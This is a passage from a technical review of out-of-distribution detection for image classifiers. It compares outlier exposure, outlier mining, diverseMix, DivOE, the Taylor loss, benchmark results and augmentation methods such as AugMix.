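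| Skip the hardest half ($q = 0.5$) | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| Easiest quarter ($q = 0.75$) | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

The hardest outliers worked best for house numbers, but skipping the hardest eighth worked better for the two CIFAR classifiers. *ATOM* attributes the difference to near-duplicates of CIFAR images that remain in Tiny Images, which has little in common with house numbers.

In the CIFAR-100 column, every slice of the sorted list beat random sampling, including the easiest quarter, which doesn't fit a simple preference for hard outliers. One possible reason is that the easiest images are the least likely to show a CIFAR object, so choosing them cleans the pool. Chance may also have contributed, since each figure comes from a single training run.

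The networks in the table were also trained against attacks, in which someone slightly changes each pixel of an outlier to make the detector accept it. On CIFAR-10, plain outlier exposure missed 3.66% of unaltered outliers and 99.94% of attacked ones. *ATOM* applies such changes to half the outliers in each training batch. This cut the share of attacked outliers missed to 44.31% with random outliers and 20.55% with mined ones. With mining but no attack training, the detector still missed 99.90%. The full method took 21 hours to train, compared with 5 for outlier exposure, and did not reduce classification accuracy.

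Changing the pool sometimes affected results more than changing how outliers were selected from it. The researchers also tried ImageNet-RC, a pool of small random crops from ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, switching from Tiny Images to ImageNet-RC cut the share of outliers missed from 49.21% to 18.52% with plain outlier exposure, and from 32.30% to 15.49% with mining. For CIFAR-10, the same switch raised it from 3.66% to 9.70% with plain outlier exposure, and from 1.69% to 4.08% with mining. With ImageNet-RC, the hardest outliers worked best for every classifier, which supports the near-duplicate explanation.

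Later comparisons also found that the benefit of mining varies with the pool. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2023) fine-tuned trained classifiers with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. On CIFAR-10, mining without attack training gave an FPR95 of 17.76%, worse than the 13.76% from plain outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the two were about the same (27.58% and 27.67%). POEM, a later mining method that adds some exploration when choosing outliers near the boundary, did no better on CIFAR-10 and only slightly better on CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet has only 200 classes, so a selection method has less to choose from.

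### More kinds of outlier

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that more outlier classes helped, but their test may not have separated variety from the number of images. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, using a CIFAR-100 classifier and outliers from ImageNet-RC.

In one test they kept all 1,000 ImageNet categories and cut the number of images in steps to a tenth. Detection stayed fairly stable. In the other they kept the number of images at a tenth of the collection, about 128,000, and cut the categories from 1,000 to 100, so each category supplied about 1,280 images instead of 128. Every method they tried became much worse. They averaged three runs, which makes this the clearest evidence that variety matters more than quantity, at least for far-OOD test images and at these sizes.

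A developer who cannot collect more categories might try to make them. The method of Yao and colleagues, diverseMix, blends pairs of outliers pixel by pixel:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random, but on average it favours the outlier that the network finds more familiar. The average weight of $x_i$ is

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T} + e^{S(x_j)/T}}$$

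where $S$ is the negative of the energy and $T$ is a temperature, which they set to 10 for CIFAR. For two outliers with energies of −10 and −3, the blend takes on average 67% of its pixel values from the first and 33% from the second. The method therefore seeks hard outliers as well as new ones.

Blending accounts for much of the gain. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 16.30% without blending, 12.56% when the blending weights ignored the scores, and 8.51% with the full method. Lowering the temperature to 1 raised it to 15.62%, so preferring hard images helped little without real mixing. At that temperature, the outlier with energy −10 would get 99.9% of the weight, and the blend would be almost a copy of the harder image.

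Yao and colleagues argue that blending works because it changes what an image shows, whereas changing only its colours does not add new kinds of outlier. Their evidence on colour is inconsistent. In the main text, random colour changes raise the CIFAR-100 FPR95 from 16.30% for unaltered outliers to 24.36%. In the appendix, the same method has an FPR95 of 14.47%, a small improvement over unaltered outliers. If the appendix is right, some of the benefit of variety may come from changes in appearance alone.

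On CIFAR-100 the full method also beat the mining methods, with 8.51% against 18.77% for mining without attack training and 15.14% for POEM. It took about a quarter of POEM's training time.

A larger experiment included near-OOD images, which come from unfamiliar classes that look like familiar ones. The classifier learned 200 ImageNet categories, and the other 800 supplied the outliers. Compared with plain outlier exposure, blending raised the far-OOD AUROC from 90.51% to 91.35% but slightly lowered the near-OOD AUROC, from 86.86% to 86.36%. Yao and colleagues suggest that blended images resemble far-OOD inputs more than near-OOD ones.

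### Extending a limited set

Zhu and colleagues also start from a set of outliers that leaves gaps, but they change images one at a time. Their method, DivOE, takes part of each batch of outliers and computes which small pixel changes would most increase the outlier exposure loss. These changes make the classifier more confident in one of its labels. DivOE repeats this step several times, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, and then trains the classifier to give the altered image equal class probabilities. It leaves the rest of the batch unchanged.

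This is nearly the same operation as the attack training in *ATOM*, but Zhu and colleagues use it to detect ordinary outliers. With Tiny ImageNet as the pool, it lowered the FPR95 from 13.76% to 11.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.67% to 24.80% on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in accuracy. Adding it to selection by mining also lowered the CIFAR-10 FPR95, from 17.76% to 15.30%.

Altering every outlier in the batch could make detection worse than plain outlier exposure, and large pixel changes removed the benefit of altering them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training set needs a spread of outliers, not only the hardest ones. This agrees with the CIFAR results from mining, where the hardest images were not the best choice.

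Yao and colleagues define diversity by the kinds of object in the outlier pool. By that definition DivOE adds none, because an altered photograph of a mailbox still shows a mailbox. In their comparison, DivOE's FPR95 was higher than plain outlier exposure's on CIFAR-10 (11.41% against 9.66%) and slightly lower on CIFAR-100 (18.91% against 19.54%). They took some of the baseline figures from POEM's paper, so differences in training may explain part of these gaps. But the gain that Zhu and colleagues measured with 200 outlier classes did not clearly carry over to a pool of 1,000.

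### Pools that contain familiar images

All these methods assume that the pool contains only outliers. A large web collection will also contain pictures of the classifier's own classes, and nobody can check millions of images by hand. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the damage by deliberately contaminating a pool. They trained a classifier on half of the CIFAR training images, with labels, and mixed the other half, without labels, into the 300K Random Images.

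The table gives the FPR95 averaged over six far-OOD test sets and five runs. Fukuda and Aizawa do not state whether they count in-distribution or OOD inputs as positive, but lower is better either way. Without outlier training, the energy score gave 33.35% on CIFAR-10 and 74.67% on CIFAR-100.

| Share of real outliers in training batches | CIFAR-10, plain (%) | CIFAR-10, Taylor (%) | CIFAR-100, plain (%) | CIFAR-100, Taylor (%) |
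|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.06 | 11.38 | 82.28 | 61.29 |
| 10% | 16.76 | 8.67 | 78.01 | 50.85 |
| 50% | 6.63 | 5.22 | 57.78 | 42.83 |
| 90% | 4.57 | 4.46 | 50.54 | 42.08 |
| 100% | 4.31 | 4.28 | 50.14 | 41.48 |

When real outliers made up only 5% or 10% of the pool, plain outlier exposure made the CIFAR-100 detector worse than no outlier training. Light contamination did little harm, raising the CIFAR-100 figure by only 0.4 points when 10% of the outliers were familiar images.

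Familiar images in the outlier pool do disproportionate damage, because the outlier exposure loss is greatest where the classifier is most confident. Suppose a ten-class network correctly classifies a CIFAR image hidden in the pool, giving its class a probability of 0.991 and each of the others 0.001. The image's loss is 6.22, and before the loss is weighted, its gradient pushes the largest logit down with a magnitude of 0.89. A real outlier with a probability of 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other nine has a loss of only 2.76 and a gradient of 0.45 on the largest logit.

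Fukuda and Aizawa weaken that correction by replacing each logarithm in the loss with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series:

$$-\log p \approx \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

The printed formula has $n!$ in the denominator, but the series for the logarithm has $n$. Cutting off the series multiplies the slope for each class by $1 - (1-p)^t$, which is close to zero when $p$ is tiny. With $t = 20$, the push on the hidden CIFAR image falls from 0.89 to 0.017, while the push on the real outlier falls only from 0.45 to 0.27. Images that the classifier recognises with confidence then have little effect on training.

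The best value of $t$ depends on the pool and the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with one of the test sets, the best value was 20 terms when 90% of the pool was familiar and 30 terms when half of it was. On CIFAR-100, the best value was 300, the largest they tried. They used validation data to choose $t$ for the main results, and acknowledge that this sensitivity to the pool and classifier makes tuning harder.

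The contamination in this experiment was also easy to recognise, because the hidden images came from the same dataset as the labelled ones and the classifier was confident about most of them. A web pool is more likely to contain a familiar object in an unfamiliar style, such as a drawing of a truck. The classifier may be unsure about the drawing, and the Taylor loss would then treat it much like a real outlier, which would train the detector to reject inputs that have only undergone a covariate shift.

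### Why hard and clean conflict

Mining selects pool images that the network scores as familiar. Images that actually show known classes fit this criterion best, so mining can increase contamination. Suppose 2% of a sample of 400,000 images show known classes. With random selection, 2% of the training outliers are contaminated. If all 8,000 of those images rank in the hardest quarter and mining keeps only that quarter, the share rises to 8%.

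Even so, contamination may not fully explain why the hardest quarter did so poorly on CIFAR-100. Selecting a quarter of the sample can raise the contaminated share at most fourfold, and Fukuda and Aizawa found a 10% share did very little harm. Their training differed from that in *ATOM*, so the comparison is rough. Tiny Images may contain many more pictures of CIFAR-100 classes than the researchers assumed, or very hard outliers may harm training for some other reason. Counting by hand how many of the hardest images belong to known classes would help decide between these explanations.

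Removing contamination also has a drawback. The Taylor loss acts on confidence, so it also passes over real outliers that the classifier confidently mislabels, which are the errors that most need correcting. Fukuda and Aizawa suggest this is probably why their loss did not consistently combine well with DivOE, which generates such outliers. On CIFAR-100, with a half-contaminated pool, adding DivOE raised the FPR95 from 45.48% to 47.64% with the Taylor loss, and from 54.56% to 56.90% with the plain loss.

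On CIFAR-100, the Taylor loss beat plain outlier exposure even with a clean pool, 41.48% to 50.14% (lower is better). This seems to be evidence against using hard outliers, since the loss gives less weight to the outliers that look most like known classes to the classifier. But the test sets contain only far-OOD images, so they would not show whether ignoring hard outliers makes a detector worse at rejecting new classes that resemble known ones. The same limitation applies to the advice in *ATOM* to skip the hardest eighth of outliers.

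A developer can avoid part of this conflict by using a pool that shares no classes with the training data, as when one contains house numbers and the other natural photographs. Such a pool is much harder to find for a skin classifier. A large unlabelled collection of skin photographs would contain both diseases outside the classifier's classes and ordinary melanomas, and a low OOD score cannot separate them. A dermatologist would have to label the hardest images before training.

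### What the guarantees assume

Three of these methods come with a theorem, and each theorem assumes some restriction on the outliers that the detector will meet. Yao and colleagues assume that the auxiliary outliers are a subset of the possible test outliers and contain no familiar images. Among the detectors that make the fewest errors on the training data, they consider the one with the highest test error. Adding new kinds of outlier can only remove detectors from this group, so the highest test error in the group cannot rise. They therefore prove that an upper bound on the error does not rise, which is weaker than proving that a trained network's error falls.

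The bound can also be very loose. A detector can fit the training data perfectly by rejecting only the kinds of outlier in the auxiliary set and accepting everything else, and the theorem allows networks flexible enough to come close to this. If 90% of the test outliers are of other kinds, such a detector misses 90% of them, and the bound must cover this case. Adding a kind of outlier to the auxiliary set lowers this part of the bound only by that kind's share of the test outliers.

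That limits what the theorem can explain about blending. Its proof treats blends (two images laid over each other) as new kinds of outlier, but the test sets contain ordinary photographs. Blends would account for almost none of the test outliers, so adding them would hardly change the bound. The measured improvement must depend on how real networks generalise from blends to photographs, which the theorem does not cover.

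Zhu and colleagues prove that outliers closer to the familiar data lower an upper bound on the false positive rate, assuming that the data come from a simple Gaussian mixture and the detector has a straight boundary. The proof doesn't cover outliers that lie in several directions, where a straight boundary can fail completely.

The theorem in *ATOM* allows test outliers in any direction, but requires most of them to be far enough away. If familiar data follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, most test outliers must lie farther from the centre than

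$$\tau = \sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma + \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the width of the gap between familiar data and outliers, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel. With enough data, the share of test outliers that the mined detector misses is at most the share that lies within this distance.

"Enough data" here means a very large pool. Mining reduces the number of familiar examples needed by a factor of about $\gamma^2$, but the number of pool images in the theorem grows as $e^{C\gamma^4}$, where $C$ is a large constant. For a CIFAR image, $d$ is 3,072, the number of pixel values. With $\gamma = d^{1/8}$, the value *ATOM* uses as an illustration, $\gamma^4$ is about 55, so the theorem would require more than $10^{23}$ pool images even if $C$ were only 1. A variant of the theorem needs far fewer, but it assumes that the useful outliers surround the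 familiar data evenly.

Even with an unlimited pool, the theorem gives no guarantee for outliers within the distance $\tau$. An unlisted skin disease that closely resembles the listed ones could fall within that distance, and the detector could miss every case without violating the bound.

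## Outlier exposure retested: separate categories, larger images and changed appearance

Most of the tests described so far used far-OOD images, and some took their training and test outliers from the same collection. A stricter test must use different categories for the training and test outliers. If both sets contain photographs of bottles, the network can learn to reject bottles during training, which is ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark and designed version 1.5 so that the outliers for training, validation and testing share no categories.

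### Results with separate categories

To make training outliers for the two CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues started with the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories and removed the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, which is one of the test sets. They then used WordNet to remove another 203 related to CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 categories make up TIN-597. For larger images, they trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet categories (ImageNet-200) and used the other 800 as outliers.

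They did not try outlier training on the full ImageNet-1K. Outliers from outside the test categories are hard to find at that scale, since one test set covers 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. No method that trains on outliers had yet succeeded on ImageNet-1K.

The table compares outlier exposure with the plain softmax score, averaged over three training runs.

| Classifier | Training | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
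|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.0 | 90.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 80.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 88.3 | 81.4 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 83.3 | 90.1 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | Outlier exposure | 84.8 | 89.0 | 85.8 |

Outlier exposure scored highest of any method on near-OOD images for both CIFAR datasets. On far-OOD images, several methods that need no outliers did better. LogitNorm, which trains on logits scaled to a fixed length, reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10. ASH, which deletes a large part of a trained network's late activations before scoring, reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200.

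Training on outliers did not always improve results. UDG, which uses clustering to pick the outliers out of a mixed pool, lowered near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 to 74.3% and accuracy to 68.1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier training helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no categories, but both consist of ImageNet photographs, while the CIFAR images came from Tiny Images. A CIFAR network can therefore lower its training loss by learning how shrunken ImageNet photographs differ from CIFAR ones, and the same differences would help it detect the Tiny ImageNet test images. On ImageNet-200, the inliers and outliers come from the same source, so the network can't use this shortcut, which may be why the near-OOD gain there was only 1.5 points.

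The CIFAR-100 average is consistent with this explanation. It is the mean of the scores against CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. If the detector scored 100% against Tiny ImageNet, an average of 88.3% would mean only 76.6% against CIFAR-10, where Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no gain. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the same calculation gives at least 89.6% against CIFAR-100. The softmax score averaged 88.0% over the two near-OOD sets, so the source of the images probably does not explain the whole improvement.

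### How doubt spreads to familiar objects

The accuracy column above covers only ordinary test images, but Li and colleagues also measured accuracy on images whose appearance had changed. They used the OpenOOD code to train one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure, with TIN-597 as the outliers. Both networks trained for 100 epochs, the outlier weight was 0.5, and the results are averages of three runs.

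The outlier-trained network detected new classes better on most test sets, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very unlike the photographs in TIN-597. Its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. These images came from CIFAR-10-C, which contains 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, and from STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other collections of the same kinds of object.

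STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 also come from ImageNet. If the network had learned to give low confidence to any image that looked like an ImageNet photograph, it would do so for ImageNet photographs of trucks as well as bottles. This cannot be the full explanation, because CIFAR-10-C consists of altered CIFAR photographs.

Li and colleagues call the damage to ordinary accuracy significant too. But Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.4 points with nearly the same training, so most of the harm seems to occur on the altered images.

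Lower confidence alone does not make a classifier choose the wrong label. In the formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues, an ideal outlier-trained network mixes the ordinary class probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, which leaves their order unchanged. Suppose an ordinary network gives a blurred truck a probability of 0.90 for "truck" and 0.08 for "automobile". If blur makes the image look like an outlier, so that $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is 0.1, the two probabilities become 0.18 and 0.098, and "truck" is still the more likely label.

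But it wins by much less, as the gap between the two logits has shrunk from 2.42 to 0.61. An error of 1 in favour of "automobile" would reverse the prediction at the smaller gap but not at the larger one. Real networks make such errors, particularly on images unlike those they trained on, so training a network to be less confident can also make it less accurate.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, try to prove that the two goals conflict. For a classifier with $K$ classes, their theorem puts a floor under the error on altered images of known classes:

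$$\text{Err}_{\text{altered}} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} - \log K\big]^{1/2} - 2d$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier exposure loss on new-class test images, $\log K$ is its minimum, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the type of classifier and the two groups of images. As the loss approaches its minimum, the subtracted term shrinks and the floor rises.

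The quantity $d$ measures how differently classifiers of the given type can behave on the two groups. Computing it means finding the pair of classifiers that disagree most on the altered images while agreeing most on the new classes. If no pair does both, $d$ is small, and whatever a network learns about new classes must also affect its predictions on altered images.

The theorem has two limitations. It measures error by cross-entropy loss, which rises as the classifier becomes less certain, even when the label stays correct. In the truck example, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.71 without a single wrong answer. The bound also depends on $d$ being small. A network flexible enough to separate blurred trucks from new objects could bring $d$ close to its maximum of 1, and the bound might then rule out nothing. *The Best of Both Worlds* argues that $d$ is small because new classes are very diverse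 and some closely resemble familiar ones. That makes a conflict plausible for those similar classes, but it doesn't show that the two groups as a whole are hard to separate.

Training on the energy score can also flatten the probabilities, even though its loss doesn't explicitly reward equal ones. When gradient descent raises an outlier's energy, it pushes each logit down in proportion to that class's probability. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, it pushes the largest logit down 18 times as strongly as either of the others, so the gap between them narrows.

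*The Best of Both Worlds* reports that six existing methods that train on outliers all made more errors on altered images than the plain softmax baseline did. Slight noise lowered the accuracy of some of the best detectors by about 15%.

### What detectors respond to

Detectors can mistake a changed appearance for a new class even if they never train on outliers. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) designed a test for this in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A standard benchmark measures how well a detector separates new classes from images like the training set. The full-spectrum version adds altered images of known classes, which the detector should also accept.

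In the digit benchmark, the network learns the handwritten digits of MNIST. The detector should also accept house numbers from SVHN and postal digits from USPS, but reject letters from notMNIST. In the standard test, the energy score separated the letters from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 99.67%. When the other digits also counted as in-distribution, the AUROC fell to 25.49%. MNIST supplies only about 22% of the digits in the full test. If the detector still ranked those correctly against the letters, a letter had only about a 5% chance of scoring as more out-of-distribution than a house number or postal digit.

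Yang, Zhou and Liu then built a score using only the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer features, which mostly record an image's style. It reached 99.79% against the letters in the standard test. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly on that test without recognising any letter or digit.

Their own method subtracts this style score from a score based on the network's final features. It raised the full-spectrum AUROC for letters to 96.74%, but it did worse where appearance was a useful cue. In the standard test it scored 77.26% against textures, compared with 99.93% for energy.

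In a medical example from the same work, a network learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and the detector was supposed to accept X-rays from two other sources and reject CT scans. The softmax score had an AUROC of 11.31%, so the network usually assigned higher confidence to a CT scan than to a chest X-ray.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K, adding corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of the known classes. The softmax score's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points. The classifier's accuracy on known-class images also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%. The classifier may therefore have misclassified many of the images that the detector wrongly flagged under the benchmark's rules.

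Test sets of new classes often differ from the training images in source and style as well. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove that difference by choosing new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's. They removed categories that contain an ImageNet-1K class or fall within one ("frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream). They also dropped all living things because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and another 6 checking images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

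Nine detectors were tested on 13 networks, none of which had been trained on outliers. Newer detectors had done much better than the softmax score on an earlier test set, OpenImage-O, where ASH scored 90.1% and softmax 84.6%. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH scored 79.5% and softmax 79.8%, and no detector beat softmax by as much as one point. The earlier improvement may have come largely from differences in appearance.

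All nine detectors scored below 50% at separating ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, toys and other renditions. The softmax score was the best at 48.0%, and energy scored 38.9%. The detectors tended to rate renditions of known objects as more likely to be out-of-distribution than photographs of unknown objects.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached a more favourable result by grading how far images differed from ImageNet-1K. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure differences in content and style separately for about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images. They then sorted the images into eight levels of content shift and eight levels of style shift. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of content shift to the highest.

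Style shift had less effect than content shift and, contrary to what one might expect, made detection worse. For the softmax score, the AUROC fell by about 2 points with each extra level of style shift, whereas it rose by 5.6 points with each level of content shift. Long and colleagues call the effect of style small, but it adds up to about 14 points over the whole range.

The apparent conflict with ImageNet-OOD probably comes from how extreme the styles were. ImageNet-21K contains mostly photographs, while ImageNet-R contains drawings and toys. When Long and colleagues generated images in 51 stronger styles, such as papercut, stained glass and pixel art, the trend reversed for many detectors, and images in more unusual styles became easier to flag. Moderate changes in style may make an object's class harder to recognize, while extreme changes may be enough on their own for a detector to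 reject the image. The result also depends on CLIP, which separates content from style imperfectly.

Changes in lighting and camera settings can move detectors' scores for known objects anywhere from clearly familiar to clearly foreign. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) found this in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, where they displayed 2,000 pictures of known objects on a screen and took about 202,000 photographs of them, varying the room lights and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Some photographs had lost so much detail that no classifier could be expected to recognise the object.

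Baek and colleagues therefore favour a definition that depends on the model, in which the detector should accept an altered image only if the classifier labels it correctly. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted only correctly classified ImageNet-R images as acceptable, the softmax score's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose from 48.0% to 76.1%. Much of its apparent failure to recognise new classes had come from flagging images of known classes that the classifier mislabelled, and this definition counts those flags as justified. But the definition doesn't help someone who wants to collect images of new diseases for a later version of a skin classifier, since the flagged images would include many bad photographs of known diseases.

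### The case against outlier exposure

Li and colleagues go further than reporting a loss of accuracy. They extend their objection to softmax and energy scores to outlier exposure itself. The argument has four premises:

1. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, so a new class can look familiar to it.
2. Uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether any label fits.
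3. Features that separate the training images from one set of outliers often fail on another set.
4. Training for doubt on a wide range of outliers also creates doubt about altered images of known classes.

They conclude that adding outliers does not fix the mismatch between what classifiers learn and what detection requires, and that researchers should instead try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

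There is good evidence that new classes can look familiar to a network. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 53.7%. Outlier exposure can help with this problem, because training on outliers that include dogs pushes the network to learn what distinguishes them from cats.

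The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also applies to ordinary classifiers. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects that each deserve a label, so a network's predictions for them should be uncertain. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Outlier exposure partly addresses this problem too, because the ideal network's confidence depends on $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, which is close to the quantity Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate. However, this probability concerns one particular set of outliers, and the softmax score still mixes it with uncertainty about the label.

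The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the training carries over to other outliers. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and to put cups and skyscrapers in a third "reject" class meant for everything else. When tested on the remaining classes, the network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

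However, two outlier classes are a very small sample. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that going from 10 outlier classes to 30 clearly improved detection, and *ATOM* trained a reject class on millions of web images with good results on far-OOD tests. The keyboard and porcupine experiment shows that a reject class can fail when its examples cover too little, but not how often a broad collection will fail. The lack of any gain on MNIST is better evidence, because TIN-597 has 597 classes. Even so, the CIFAR-10 detector in OpenOOD improved by more than 5 points on average over four far-OOD sets that included MNIST.

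The premise about altered images has experimental support, but the size of the loss may depend on the training. One possible reply is to give the outliers less weight. For the ideal network, the loss implies

$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of the training images and the outliers. Suppose a blurred truck is four times as typical of the outliers as of the training images. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, its probability of being an inlier is 0.33. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, it is 0.71, so the network stays much more confident. An object that is 100 times as typical of the outliers would still get only 0.09.

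Reducing the weight $\lambda$ does not distinguish the blurred truck from a new object that is also four times as typical of the outliers. Both probabilities rise together, and the formula still ranks images in the same order. A smaller $\lambda$ may protect the classifier's accuracy, but it cannot by itself enable the detector to identify which unusual images show known classes.

Another reply is that a network might keep more of its robustness if it trains with outliers only briefly, after it has learned its classes. Li and colleagues used outliers for all 100 epochs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues usually added them only for ten final epochs. Measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after brief fine-tuning, at several values of $\lambda$, would test both replies.

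### Training for detection and robustness together

In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) change the objective instead. Their method, SCONE, trains on the unlabelled images that a classifier receives in use, an unsorted mixture of ordinary images, altered images of known classes and images of new classes. Training raises the energy of as many of these images as possible above zero. It must also keep the labelled training images below a negative energy margin and preserve the classifier's accuracy.

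An earlier method, WOODS, is the same as SCONE except that its margin is zero. It can place the boundary right beside the training images, which leaves altered images on the wrong side. SCONE's margin forces the training images further from the boundary, and altered images that the network represents similarly should move with them.

A two-class example shows how this can protect accuracy. Suppose the logits are always $d/2$ and $-d/2$, so the sign of $d$ decides the label. The energy is then roughly $-|d|/2$. If the margin requires an energy below −5, every training image must have a $|d|$ of at least about 10. An alteration that changes $d$ by at most 3 leaves $|d|$ at about 7 or above and doesn't change the sign of $d$, so the label stays correct.

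Bai and colleagues prove their result for a setting like this one, and the proof depends on tying the two logits together. An ordinary network can meet an energy margin just by raising all its logits equally, so experiments are needed to show whether the margin helps a real network.

In one experiment, the unlabelled mixture contained MNIST digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. SCONE classified 96.51% of the corrupted digits correctly, compared with 88.10% for WOODS, and missed fewer clothing images. The difference in accuracy was much larger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where SCONE classified 84.69% correctly and WOODS 52.76%.

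The comparison puts WOODS at a disadvantage because the method assumes that the unlabelled data contains no altered images of known classes. Here the data did contain them, so WOODS was in effect learning to reject them. Both methods were also trained on the same kinds of shift they were later tested on, which the OpenOOD rules would forbid for new classes. This setup can be realistic for a hospital that has already collected unlabelled photographs from its new camera, but such training doesn't help with a shift that has yet to occur.

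*The Best of Both Worlds* reports that SCONE still made more errors on altered images than the softmax baseline, and proposes a method, DUL, to close the gap. DUL separates uncertainty that comes from the data, such as overlap between classes, from uncertainty that comes from a mismatch between training and test distributions. A network can express the difference by predicting a spread of possible class probabilities instead of a single set. The detector can then use the width of the spread to identify unfamiliar inputs, while the classifier can use the average, which may still favour a class such as "truck" when the spread is wide.

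Of the eight methods compared, only DUL improved detection without losing accuracy on altered images. This is evidence that the conflict between the two goals is avoidable, since much of it may come from using one set of probabilities for both. Even with separate outputs, the detector still has the problem found in ImageNet-OOD, because the network has to learn to give a narrow spread to a drawing of a truck and a wide one to a photograph of an unknown object.

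## Augmenting the training images: AugMix, mixup and the loss of useful cues

Data augmentation means training a classifier on altered copies of its training images. It needs no outliers, and developers mostly use it to raise accuracy or to prepare the classifier for blur, noise and other changes in appearance. The detector computes its score from the finished classifier and has no training of its own, so augmentation can affect detection only by changing what the classifier learns.

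### How AugMix, mixup and RegMixup build an example

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build each altered image out of simple operations such as rotating, shifting or posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels:

1. Draw three operations at random, each with a random strength, and apply the first, the first two or all three to the training image.
2. Repeat this until there are three altered images.
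3. Average them pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
4. Blend the average with the original image, again with a random weight.

If the weights in step 3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original gets a weight of 0.6 in step 4, the final image is 60% original and takes 20%, 12% and 8% from the altered versions. AugMix averages the images because long chains of operations can make a photograph unrealistic.

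AugMix makes two such images, $x'$ and $x''$, from each original $x$. The class label applies only to the original, and a second term rewards the network for giving all three images similar class probabilities $p$, $p'$ and $p''$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, M) + \text{KL}(p' \,\|\, M) + \text{KL}(p'' \,\|\, M)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the average of the three sets of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If a two-class network assigns probabilities (0.9, 0.1) to the original image and (0.6, 0.4) to both copies, the average is (0.7, 0.3) and the sum of the bracketed terms divided by three is 0.054. The terms are zero when all three predictions agree.

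Like the outlier exposure loss, this term depends on the logits only through the softmax, so AugMix doesn't directly train an energy detector to accept altered images. Some of the medical experiments do this by including altered images in an energy loss.

Mixup, an older method, blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

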